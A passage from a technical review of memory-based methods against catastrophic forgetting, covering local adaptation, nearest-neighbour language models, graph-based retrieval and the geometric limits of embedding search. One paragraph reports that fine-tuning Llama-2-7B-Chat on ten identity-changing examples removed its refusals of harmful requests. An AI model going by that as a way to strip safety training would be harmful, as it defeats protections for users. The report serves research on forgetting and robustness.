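Most of these methods predate 2025, and researchers tested them on models far smaller than current ones. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments are still useful for working out how much of a repair comes from the stored examples and how much from the weights.

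### Adapting the weights for one prediction

Later work on local adaptation builds on *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (MbPA; Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018). MbPA splits a network into a lower part, the encoder, and an upper part that turns the encoder's vector into an answer. During training, the system adds each example to a store, with the vector as its key and the right answer as its value. When the store is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones. Training makes no other use of the store.

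At prediction time, the encoder turns the new input into a query q, and the system finds the K stored keys nearest to it. Each neighbour gets a weight that falls with its distance from the query:

w_k ∝ 1 / (ε + ‖h_k − q‖²).

Here h_k is the neighbour's key, and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight finite when a key matches the query exactly. Let θ be the trained weights of the upper part. The system looks for temporary weights θ′ that make the following sum small:

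Σ w_k · (loss on neighbour k with weights θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2α).

The first term favours weights that reproduce the stored answers. The second penalises moving away from the trained weights, which keeps a large network from fitting a few neighbours too closely. A larger α weakens this penalty. MbPA approximates the solution by taking a fixed number of gradient steps from θ, then makes the prediction and discards θ′.

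In the two-weight model, fitting task A's record exactly moved the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) and corrected the output from 1 to 2. With half the squared error as the loss and α = 1, the penalty stops the weights at about (0.33, 1.33), where the output is 1.67.

Adaptation can also succeed where copying a stored answer fails. For the input (2, 2), copying task A's answer gave 2 instead of 4, but the adapted weights (0.5, 1.5) give 4. The model uses the retrieved record to correct its weights, then applies them to the new input. As Sprechmann and colleagues explain, averaging the neighbours' stored values amounts to fitting a constant to them, whereas MbPA fits a function of the input.

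### Where the recovered answers come from

Sprechmann and colleagues tested MbPA on forgetting with 20 tasks made from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task rearranged the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. A small network trained on 10,000 examples of each task in turn, and the store used raw pixels as keys. Once the network had forgotten a task, a few gradient steps on well-chosen neighbours recovered its performance. Steps on records drawn at random from the whole store helped much less. MbPA also outperformed elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, except when the store held only 100 examples per task.

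This experiment can't establish that the task survived in the weights, even though learning it from scratch takes far more than a few steps. The neighbours come with their correct labels, and the nearest stored image of a handwritten digit usually shows the same digit, so the system could have taken much of the answer from the store.

The lookup also identifies the task. Images with the same rearrangement resemble each other far more than images with different rearrangements, so the nearest neighbours should come mostly from the right task. If the store covers all 20 tasks equally, 95% of randomly drawn records belong to the wrong task. This difference could explain much of why neighbours work better than random records, regardless of what remained in the weights.

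Sprechmann and colleagues measured the store's accuracy separately in an experiment on photographs. They took a network trained on half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and continued training it on all of them. After a tenth of a pass through the data, accuracy on the new classes was 16.2% for the network alone, 40.0% for the store alone and 46.2% for MbPA. The store therefore provided most of the improvement over the network without any adaptation. On the classes the network already knew, MbPA scored 68.5% and the network alone scored 71.4%, so adaptation did some harm where the weights were already good. After three passes, MbPA was ahead on both groups of classes.

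An experimenter can find out what is left in the weights only by keeping the tested answers out of the retraining material. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on facts about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

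They then retrained copies of the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies saved during those first 150 steps and 96% for one saved at the end of the new task. The retraining material did not contain the tested answers, so the weights must have kept them. This is the spurious forgetting described earlier, and Zheng and colleagues call the lost ability task alignment. The retraining set was large, but a few examples are sometimes enough. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on ten examples that gave the model a different identity lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

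In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how facts can become hidden in this way. They trained a small language model on two sets of biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones whose answers overlapped only with those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new biographies, and later declined slowly and permanently.

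In their account, the early errors on the new facts all push the model towards the same group of answers. Because the internal patterns for old and new people share a common part, this push also moves all the old patterns in the same direction. The model then favours answers in that group over the old answers outside it, although the differences between the old patterns are almost intact. The network also rescales each pattern to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with the new answers too, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts are not reversed and keep accumulating.

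This suggests two kinds of repair. If a common shift has hidden many facts, correcting it could restore them all, and a few old records of the same general kind might be enough. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. A fact that later training has erased needs its own record. Neighbours supply both kinds of help at once, so recovered accuracy is a poor measure of what the weights retained.

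### Local adaptation on a stream of text

de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, combined local adaptation with replay in a system called MbPA++. Its predictor was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which learned five text-classification datasets in a single pass. The datasets covered news, two kinds of product and business reviews, encyclopedia articles and questions from the web, with 575,000 training examples in all. The system did not know which dataset an example came from.

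The store held every example. After every 10,000 new examples, the system replayed 100 random old ones. For each test example, it retrieved 32 neighbours and took 30 gradient steps on them. The table gives accuracy after training, averaged over four dataset orders.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No store | 18.4 |
| Replay only | 57.8 |
| Local adaptation only | 68.8 |
| Replay, with adaptation to random records | 58.2 |
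| Replay, with adaptation to nearest neighbours (MbPA++) | 70.6 |
| Joint training on all five datasets | 73.6 |

Adapting to neighbours added nearly 13 points to replay, while adapting to random records added almost nothing, so the benefit here depended on retrieving relevant records. Relevance mattered less on question answering, where adapting to neighbours scored about 62 and adapting to random records scored 59.7.

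Some of the 13 points, however, have little to do with forgetting. In one of the four orders, the network without a store scored only 8.1% on the dataset it had just trained on. Even a network trained on that dataset alone reached only 30.5%, against 95.9% with joint training. The network had failed to learn the material, and local adaptation made up for it. Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2020) reran the comparison in *Efficient Meta Lifelong-Learning with Limited Memory*. Replay alone scored 69.1%, and MbPA++ with a better-tuned learning rate for adaptation scored 75.3%, so adding local adaptation to replay gained about 6 points.

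The most important result for retrieval is that MbPA++ does significantly better when the network that computes its keys is frozen. It uses a second copy of BERT that never changes. In preliminary experiments, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues let the key network keep training, as in the original MbPA, and the model did only slightly better than with random retrieval. They attribute this to key drift, which makes new queries land closer to recently stored keys than to old ones, regardless of content.

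Even with a frozen encoder, which cannot drift, retrieval misses some useful stored records. In one example, the query asked for the name of Bohemond's nephew. The store held other questions about nephews, such as "who was the nephew of leopold", but their wording was too different for any of them to be among the query's 1,000 nearest neighbours.

Local adaptation can also make a prediction worse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on the most recent dataset was 82.1% without a store, 81.8% with replay and 78.6% with MbPA++. The weights already suited that dataset, and 30 steps on a few neighbours made them overfit.

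Local adaptation did much more damage when the stored examples were badly chosen. When the store held only the 1% of examples that the model was least certain about, MbPA++ scored 41.2%, and switching off local adaptation raised the score to 65.4%. These examples did not cover the data well, so the nearest ones often came from the wrong dataset.

### Making adaptation cheaper

Local adaptation is slow because every test example needs its own round of training. Wang and colleagues measured 66.6 hours for the 38,000 test examples of the classification task, or more than six seconds each. Their alternative, Meta-MbPA, took 2.9 hours and stored only 1% of the training examples. Its average accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 75.3% for MbPA++ with the full store and 73.1% with a 1% store.

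Meta-MbPA changes how the weights are trained. Ordinary training makes the weights good at the current examples, even though the system will adapt them before it predicts. Meta-MbPA first takes a trial adaptation step, which turns the weights θ into

θ̃ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on stored examples),

where α is now the learning rate. It then updates θ so as to lower the loss of the adapted weights θ̃ on the current example. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains to become easy to adapt. Without it, accuracy with the 1% store fell by 4.2 points. A rule that favours examples unlike those already in the store added another 0.5 points over random selection.

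Meta-MbPA's time saving comes from adapting the weights only once, with 30 steps on records drawn at random from the whole store, and using the result for the entire test set. This amounts to brief replay just before the test rather than retrieval in the usual sense, and it added 1.4 points. A shared adaptation can't give different corrections to different inputs. Wang and colleagues also note that the speed advantage disappears if questions arrive one at a time and each needs a fresh adaptation. As a compromise, they suggest adapting once for each cluster of similar inputs.

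*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to larger language models, fine-tuning a model on text retrieved from a huge database before each test instance. A replication, *Reproducibility Report* (2025), used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and cut the number of neighbours from 50 to 20 because running time was limited.

### Mixing stored answers into the output

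A system can avoid gradient steps altogether by combining the model's probabilities with probabilities from the retrieved records. The nearest-neighbour language model in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) does this for every token it predicts. Its store has one record for each token in a text collection. Each record's value is that token, and its key is the model's internal vector for the preceding text.

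To predict a token, the system retrieves the nearest keys, 1,024 of them in the main experiments. Each one contributes exp(−distance) to the token stored with it, and dividing by the total turns these sums into probabilities, p_kNN. The final prediction is

p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM,

where p_LM is the model's own prediction and λ sets how much the neighbours count.

Suppose that later training has damaged the model. It now gives the old, correct answer a probability of 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.90. The store still holds good records, and the neighbours give the correct answer 0.75 and the wrong one 0.25. At λ = 0.25, the results are

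correct answer: 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23
wrong answer: 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.74.

The system found the right records and still gives the wrong answer. The correct answer wins only if the neighbours' preference for it, multiplied by λ, exceeds the model's preference for the wrong one, multiplied by 1 − λ. The neighbours prefer the correct answer by 0.50 and the model prefers the wrong one by 0.85, so λ has to be greater than

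0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50) ≈ 0.63.

At λ = 0.25, even unanimous neighbours can't overturn a preference of more than a third.

These values of λ are realistic. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the model had trained on the same kind of text as the test, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia had to predict books. In the example, 0.65 would be just enough to favour the correct answer, giving it a probability of 0.51 against 0.48 for the wrong one. But a higher λ gives more influence to neighbours that are irrelevant or out of date. If the answer had changed since the records were stored and the model had learned the new one, the same four probabilities with a λ of 0.65 would favour the outdated answer.

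A fixed λ can't suit both cases, so later work made it vary. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) trains a small network to predict λ from the preceding text, and skips retrieval where the predicted value is lowest. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) groups queries by their similarity to the best retrieved record and finds the best λ for each group on held-out data. Either rule could become outdated if the model's weights keep changing, because a λ chosen when the model was reliable on a subject will be too low once the model has forgotten it.

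Mixing can greatly reduce perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a store of about 3 billion tokens lowered it to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion. A store of books lowered the Wikipedia model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89.

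Retrieval can also improve predictions for reasons other than remembering. Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 even when the store held the same text that the model had trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) traces part of this effect to the use of a second internal representation of the text, and finds that combining the two representations recovers 55% of the benefit without retrieval. An improvement after adding a store is therefore weak evidence that the store supplied something the weights had lost. The experiments also kept the model fixed. Because the model produces the keys, updating its weights would create the same mismatch that spoiled retrieval in MbPA.

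Whether mixing or local adaptation (MbPA) works better depends on the data. In the ImageNet experiment, mixing the store's answers with the network's gave 31.6% accuracy on new classes early in training, compared with 46.2% for MbPA. On a set of Wikipedia articles, mixing in recently seen words lowered an older language model's perplexity from 65.9 to 51.3, while MbPA lowered it only to 56.0 and using both lowered it to 49.4.

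### Storing only what the model predicts badly

A store that records every token grows as fast as the stream. *Learn to Memorize* (Peng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reduces this growth with a mixture-of-neighbours induction memory (MoNIM), which works like a nearest-neighbour language model but stores a token only if the system, including its existing store, predicted it badly. The basic threshold for storage is a log-probability below −1.5, or about 22%. The threshold drops to about 5% if the token was already the system's top prediction, and rises, making storage more likely, if the system gave another token a much higher probability.

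For each prediction, a small extra network sets λ, the balance between the model and the retrieved examples. Its inputs include the model's probability distribution and how densely stored examples surround the query. When relevant examples are sparse, the prediction relies mainly on the model. The model also handles the more complex reasoning, since retrieved examples supply only local evidence about the next token.

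Peng and colleagues ran the system with the smallest GPT-2 model on a stream of news articles from the first half of 2020, totaling 439 million tokens. They updated the search index daily.

| System | Share of tokens stored | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0% | 24.1 |
| Random storage | 60% | 15.0 |
| Full storage | 100% | 9.0 |
| MoNIM | 50% | 8.6 |

Choosing what to store mattered, because random storage used more space and did much worse. The store grew more slowly over time. On news from July 2020, a system that had already processed the first six months stored 44% of tokens, while a new system stored 60%.

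Some of the large drop in perplexity may have occurred because the test articles came from the same days as the stored ones, and news outlets often publish the same story in similar words. On a harder test, Wikipedia articles about events of the same months, next-word accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.8%.

After MoNIM had processed all six months of news, its perplexity on January's articles was 9.4, barely above its best of 9.3 at any point in the stream. Fine-tuning the model on the stream instead raised its perplexity on those articles from a best of 18.0 to 20.4. But MoNIM never updates the language model's weights, so there was no forgetting in the weights for the stored examples to repair.

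MoNIM's storage rule omits tokens the system can already predict, so it depends on the weights staying fixed. If later training destroyed the ability to predict those tokens, the store would have no record of them to help restore it. A frozen model can still predict what the rule leaves out, which helps explain why storing poorly predicted material works here, although similar rules did badly for replay in the tests by Araujo and colleagues and for local adaptation in MbPA++. A system that updates its weights would also need some records of what it currently does well.

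### Learning which records to retrieve

All the systems discussed so far retrieve records that are similar to the input, but similar records are not always the most useful. In *Learning to Query History*, Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026) train the retrieval step on the task itself. Their classifier receives each input from a changing stream along with a few labelled past examples, some of which can be newer than its training data.

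A frozen encoder gives each past example a key, and a trainable network turns the current input into several queries. For each query, the system scores every key by its dot product with the query, converts the scores into probabilities, and samples one example. The classifier then predicts the label from the input and the sampled examples.

Sampling is a problem for gradient descent, since a record is either chosen or not and there is no small change to follow. Gammell and colleagues use a standard technique from reinforcement learning. If L is the classifier's loss after retrieving record u for input x, the gradient of the expected loss is the average of

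L · ∇log p(u | x) + ∇L.

The first term makes a record less likely to be retrieved again when the loss L was high. In practice, the system compares L with the loss from the highest-scoring records, so a choice that gives a lower loss than those records becomes more likely. The second term trains the classifier in the usual way. Only the sampled records and one short key for every past example have to be in the processor's memory, and the other records can stay on disk.

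Two artificial tests examined whether this works. In the first, the boundary between two classes gradually rotated 180 degrees, and the system trained only on the first half of the period. It retrieved 16 of 128 past examples and lost less accuracy in the second half than a classifier without history. The input had to include the time because the system otherwise struggled to find suitable examples.

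In the second test, just one of up to 256 records contained the answer. The system learned to find that record using only the classification loss. At first it could succeed only by chance, and this phase lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of records.

The main test used Amazon electronics reviews. The classifier trained on 100,000 reviews from before 2014, with another 1.9 million as history, and retrieved four records for each prediction. For later reviews, the history was a moving window of the most recent 1.9 million. Because the history was so large, the system started from plain text similarity, which already worked well, and learned a correction to it rather than learning retrieval from scratch.

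Retrieval reduced the loss of accuracy after 2014, but the change in the data was artificial. Classifiers trained on the early reviews showed little decline on later ones, possibly because the text encoder had been trained on recent data. Gammell and colleagues therefore changed the definition of a positive review from more than three stars before 2014 to more than one star afterwards. This is concept drift in the narrow sense, since a two-star review with the same text changes from negative to positive.

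Much of the improvement probably came from the moving window. The collection has about 40 million reviews from 2014 onwards, so a window of 1.9 million covers roughly half a year on average. About half a year after the change, the history would contain only labels that followed the new definition. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the system can choose between old and new records when both are available. The comparison is also with a classifier that has no history, so it doesn't show whether the learned correction improves on ordinary similarity search over the same window.

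The improvement appeared only when the classifier received the labels of the past reviews without their text. With full reviews, it was about as vulnerable to the change as a classifier without history. Gammell and colleagues suggest that the text obscured the useful signal in the labels. The classifier also tended to ignore the retrieved records early in training, before retrieval had become useful, so the retrieval step had nothing to learn from. To prevent this, the researchers hid the current input from the classifier 90% of the time during training, so that it had to rely on the records. Accuracy still fell after 2014. They propose using retrieval alongside continual learning so that the weights can be updated less often.

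## If the weights are frozen and only the store grows, does forgetting disappear?

One way to avoid catastrophic forgetting is to stop training. The system then learns only by adding records to its store, and the language model that reads them does not change. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as the default way for commercial language-model systems to keep learning.

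### The case for yes

Frozen weights can't lose anything, and new records leave the old ones intact. An operator can also correct a single record, delete it, or trace an answer back to it, which is hard to do with a fact spread across billions of weights. Methods that edit facts one after another directly in the weights begin to damage the model after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), but a database doesn't degrade this way with repeated edits.

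Freezing the weights also protects abilities unrelated to the new material. In the Llama-2 test described earlier, training on ten examples undid the model's safety training, which adding documents to a store would have left in place.

A store can even make the task easier. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare it to a shopping list, which doesn't improve the shopper's memory but lets them recognise the items rather than recall them. Similarly, a model with the right passage in its prompt only has to read the answer.

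This assumes that the encoder also stays frozen, since retraining it can cause key drift, and that the system finds the right passage.

### HippoRAG 2: following links between passages

Dense retrieval, the plain nearest-key search described earlier, has trouble when an answer depends on more than one passage. Answering "When did Lothair II's mother die?" requires one passage that names the mother, Ermengarde of Tours, and another that gives the date of her death. The second passage may not mention Lothair at all, so its vector may be far from the question's.

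HippoRAG 2, built by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, deals with this by linking passages as they arrive. A language model extracts short subject-relation-object statements from each passage, such as (Lothair II, son of, Ermengarde of Tours). Each subject or object phrase becomes a node in a graph, and each relation becomes a link between two nodes. The system also links phrases whose encoder vectors are very similar, to connect different names for the same person. Each passage gets its own node, linked to all the phrases extracted from it.

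When a question arrives, the encoder finds the statements closest to it, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining statements become the starting points for the algorithm Personalized PageRank. It ranks passages by how much time a walker would spend at each one while following links at random and repeatedly jumping back to one of the starting points. In the example, the walk can go from Lothair to Ermengarde and then to the passage about her death, even if that passage barely resembles the question.

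Passages can also be starting points, and those more similar to the question get more weight, so ordinary vector search still influences the ranking. If the language model discards every statement, the system falls back on vector search alone. The predictor then reads the top passages in their original wording.

### Panini: storing questions and answers

*PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) does more of its processing when it stores a document. A language model turns each document into a network of people, things and events, joined by short question–answer pairs. A passage about Lothair yields "Who was Lothair II married to?" with the answer "Teutberga", and the reverse, "Who was married to Teutberga?" The system indexes the people and things by keyword and the pairs by vector.

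When a question comes in, a language model splits it into steps that each need one fact, here "Who was the mother of Lothair II?" and "When did she die?" For the first step, the system searches both indexes. A reranker model then orders the results by reading each one together with the query and scoring how well they match. The system keeps up to five different answers, puts each one into the next step and searches again.

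A chain's score is the geometric mean of the scores of its steps. In an example from Rajesh and colleagues, the first search finds both Ermengarde of Tours (0.92) and Ermengarde of Hesbaye (0.78). The best matches for the second step score 0.94 and 0.93, so the chains score

√(0.92 × 0.94) ≈ 0.93 and √(0.78 × 0.93) ≈ 0.85.

The chain through Ermengarde of Tours wins, and the predictor answers 20 March 851. The predictor reads only the question–answer pairs from the surviving chains, not the original documents.

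### How much the extra structure helps

Rajesh and colleagues compared the systems on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the predictor. Two sets ask for single facts and four need several steps. The scores are averages of F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

| System | Single facts | Several steps | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 37.7 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
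| Dense retrieval (NV-Embed-v2) | 57.9 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Panini | 62.5 | 52.8 | 56.1 |

HippoRAG 2 gained about 4 points over dense retrieval on multi-step questions and nothing on single-fact questions. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report a 7-point gain on multi-step questions with a larger predictor, Llama-3.3-70B. In the comparison by Rajesh and colleagues, the gain was 8.9 points on one set but only 0.1 on another.

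Panini's lead over HippoRAG 2 comes mainly from single facts. Part of its lead over dense retrieval probably comes from splitting the question. Dense retrieval doesn't do this, and Panini's accuracy falls substantially without it. To test the store separately, Rajesh and colleagues gave Panini's records and search method to Search-R1, a system that plans its own searches. Search-R1's average rose from 47.3 to 49.4, so the store and its indexes seem to add about two points on their own.

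Panini was also better at declining to answer when the store didn't contain the answer. On a checked set of questions, it declined 73% of those with no answer in the documents, compared with 59% for HippoRAG 2, and it still had the highest score on the answerable questions.

These are good results for retrieval, but they measure forgetting only indirectly. In the main comparison, each system has the whole collection, about 6,000 to 23,000 passages, before it answers any questions. To test forgetting directly, researchers would need to ask the same questions early on and again after adding much more material.

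### Four conditions for remembering

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an external store changes the stability–plasticity dilemma without resolving it. Each new record competes with the old ones for a place among the retrieved results. A store that admits everything is plastic, but old records may rank too low for the system to retrieve them, which the paper calls functional forgetting. Admitting few records protects the old ones, but the system learns less.

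The paper divides remembering into four "gates". A past experience has to get through all of them to be of any use.

| Gate | Condition | Example of failure with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The record is still in the store | A full store deletes its oldest records |
| Access | The system retrieves the record when needed | Other records rank higher |
| Utilisation | The predictor takes the record into account | The predictor overlooks it in a long prompt |
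| Effect | The result is better than it would have been without the record | The predictor applies an old solution where it doesn't fit |

Suppose that a system keeps every record, retrieves the one it needs 60% of the time, uses it in 90% of those cases and benefits in 90% of the cases where it uses it. Past experience then helps in

1.00 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 49%

of cases. The case for yes is about the first number, which is already perfect. Access has the most room for improvement, and a larger store can make it worse.

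The paper also proposes a scaling law for memory and illustrates it with smooth curves of error against the size of the store and the amount of experience. The curves are synthetic. The authors chose the functions and constants that generate them, so the curves show what the law would look like if it were true but are not evidence for it.

The paper also reports measurements. In one experiment, the researchers gave a frozen 30-billion-parameter model a memory system called Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and stores them. At several points they tested the model on the same 50 tasks from IdeaBench, a benchmark of research ideas, and compared it with a copy whose memory they had cleared. After 64 conversations, the model with memory scored 7.1 percentage points higher than the cleared copy. It scored 10.4 points lower after 128 conversations and 13.9 points lower after 256.

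The early gain is uncertain because it shrinks to 3.2 points when the researchers pool these runs with a second set. The later harm remains after pooling, at 11.6 points. If the system had only failed to find its records, it should have scored about the same as the copy with no memory. It scored worse, so the retrieved records probably misled or distracted the predictor, which is a failure at the fourth gate. The store had also stopped growing at about 3,900 tokens, a few pages of text, so its size is very unlikely to have caused the harm.

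Accumulated errors are one possible explanation. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which letting the store grow without limit harmed agents because errors spread through it. An agent can retrieve a faulty record, act on it and store the result as a new record. The IdeaBench experiment didn't test for this. It used one memory system and one kind of task, and the same model did the scoring, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

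### How new records crowd out old ones

Retrieval can fail simply because the store grows. Suppose the record needed for a question has a similarity score of 0.80. The other records are distractors, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The needed record's score is three standard deviations above the mean, so about 0.135% of distractors score higher.

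With 1,000 distractors, about one scores higher than the record, which stays safely in the top 10. With 10,000, about 14 score higher, and the record usually drops out of the top 10, though it still makes it about 14% of the time if the scores are independent. This happens even though nobody has deleted or changed any existing record and the encoder is the same.

A better encoder delays the problem. The table shows how many distractors would score higher than the record on average, both at its original score and at 0.90.

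| Distractors in the store | Record scores 0.80 | Record scores 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 32 |

The higher score allows the store to grow about 43 times larger before the same number of distractors outrank the target. How quickly a real store reaches that point depends on what it collects. Records of fifty other dental appointments may outrank the record of the appointment being searched for, while articles about astronomy rarely will.

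The simplest remedy is to retrieve more. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that raising the amount of retrieved text from 512 to 2,048 tokens increased accuracy from 35% to 44% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories. But in the example, a store of a million records would need a list of more than 1,350, and the predictor would have to pick out the right one. A longer list therefore improves access but makes utilisation harder.

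### Measurements of accuracy against store size

To measure crowding, an experiment has to add distractors while leaving the needed records alone. Rajesh and colleagues did this with 200 multi-step questions, starting with a collection of 4,000 passages that included all those needed for the answers and enlarging it to about 12,000. Keyword and dense retrieval lost much more accuracy than Panini did. A threefold increase is modest for a system that is supposed to learn for years.

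*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) goes further, from 100,000 to a million documents. It tests agentic search, in which a language model searches repeatedly, using what it has read to decide what to look for next. Accuracy fell from 77% to 69% for a system built on keyword search. For three versions of the paper's own method, which uses relevance scores to guide the search, accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, from 81% to 78%, and from 84% to 79%. The paper suggests that the main problem was searching for words inside the retrieved files, where longer and noisier texts produced more false matches.

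Researchers disagree about which step fails as a store grows: retrieving the right passages or using them to answer. *MegaMem* (2026) attributes most of the loss at larger sizes to retrieval rather than to the model that writes the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that a basic system's score fell by 0.115 for each tenfold increase in the number of documents, while systems that extracted the relevant parts of the retrieved passages before answering hardly declined. If extraction explains the difference, the basic system must often have retrieved the passages it needed but failed to use them.

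The paper's own explanation is less convincing. For a collection of N documents, R of them relevant, it puts the chance that a retrieved document is a distractor at 1 − R/N. This formula applies to documents picked at random. With five relevant documents, the chance rises only from 0.999 to 0.9999 as the collection grows from 5,000 to 50,000 documents, which is too little to explain the decline.

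Growth can also help. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tested a store of past task attempts, shared by several agents, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its full size. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, results improved with every increase. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the success rate dipped at a middle size and then rose above its earlier level. Every subset had the same mix of records, so the larger stores contained both more good matches and more distractors.

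These findings are compatible. As a store grows, the system becomes more likely to find something useful for the average new question but less likely to find a particular old record when a question depends on it. Average performance can therefore rise while the system loses access to its oldest records. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) proposes a test that separates the two effects. The test keeps the evidence for each question fixed, adds other history around it, and records how large the store is when an agent with a limited number of searches begins to fail.

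### Sets of records that an index cannot return

Geometry also limits retrieval for questions that need several records at once. If vectors have two dimensions and length 1, every key is a point on a circle. With four records at north, east, south and west, the two keys closest to any query are neighbours, so a search for two records can return north and east but never north and south. Only four of the six possible pairs can be retrieved, and moving the points around the circle doesn't increase that number. In three dimensions, with the keys at the corners of a tetrahedron, all six pairs can be retrieved.

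Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Suppose that for every set of k records out of n, some query scores all the members of the set at least 2γ above every other record. The number of dimensions d must then be at least

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k records. The proof relies on the fact that the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, because each set contains a record that the other lacks. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere.

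With a million records and γ = 0.1, the formula requires 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web search vectors usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The proven limit therefore doesn't constrain the short lists that most memory systems retrieve.

The formula gives only a minimum, however. To find out how many dimensions are needed under ideal conditions, Weller and colleagues dispensed with text and used gradient descent to optimize the vectors directly against the test's correct answers. They added records until this could no longer make every pair retrievable. For 100 records, it needed more than 18 dimensions, although the formula requires only 4. A curve fitted to the results puts the largest workable collection at about 500,000 records for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and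 250 million for 4,096. These figures are long extrapolations from small tests. They are also optimistic, because a real encoder has to work from language and has no access to the answers in advance.

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset of simple sentences such as "Jon likes apples", with questions such as "Who likes apples?" The questions cover every pair from a small group of records. Even the best embedding models did badly, which shows that the difficulty can arise with plain language and easy questions.

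The limit applies to a store of memories, but only narrowly. A query that exactly matches a record's key will always rank that record first, unless another record has the same key, so growth doesn't make any single record impossible to retrieve. A real store also doesn't need to be able to return every possible pair of records together. Retrieval is most likely to fail on questions that need records with little in common, such as a request for everything about either of two unrelated subjects.

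Several methods get around the limit, at a price:

- A reranker reads the query and the record together, so it doesn't depend on a single vector for each. It can only reorder what the first search found, however. In the crowding example, reranking 100 candidates could recover the record from a store of 10,000 but not from a store of a million. In the comparison by Rajesh and colleagues, reranking raised keyword search from 38.6 to 43.4 and one dense encoder from 49.2 to 50.5.
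- Multi-vector search typically keeps a vector for each word or word fragment and compares them separately. Weller and colleagues recommend it as a more expressive alternative, but the index is much larger.
- Keyword search in effect has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so the limit hardly affects it. It misses records that express the same thing in different words, which helps explain why it scored 12 points below dense retrieval in the same comparison.
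- Agentic search can find north with one query and south with another. IRCoT, one such system, used about 10,700 tokens of retrieved text per question, compared with 700 for plain retrieval. It still scored lower than dense retrieval, although it had only keyword search to work with.

### When a store really does delete

A record that a search misses is still in the store, and a better query or index may find it later. But summarising or merging records can lose information permanently. Memory systems do this to save space and to turn many similar events into one general lesson. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a summary may do well on tests of overall recall even if it omits the exact date or identifier that a later action needs.

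How much a summary must lose depends on how much the records have in common. Storing 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, takes 1,000 bits. A formula in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* implies that a summary half that size will get at least 11% of them wrong, whatever the method. But fifty records of the same weekly meeting may reduce to one sentence with almost no loss, though the sentence would leave out a week when the meeting was moved.

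Summaries also tend to lose the conditions under which something was true. "Prefers morning meetings" is misleading if the user said it about one week of travel. Repeated rewriting seems to make this worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites a study in which rewriting by a language model made the stored material more useful at first and then less useful, and keeping the original episodes remained competitive. In the paper's own IdeaBench experiment, periodic merging roughly halved the store, but using the memory still lowered the score.

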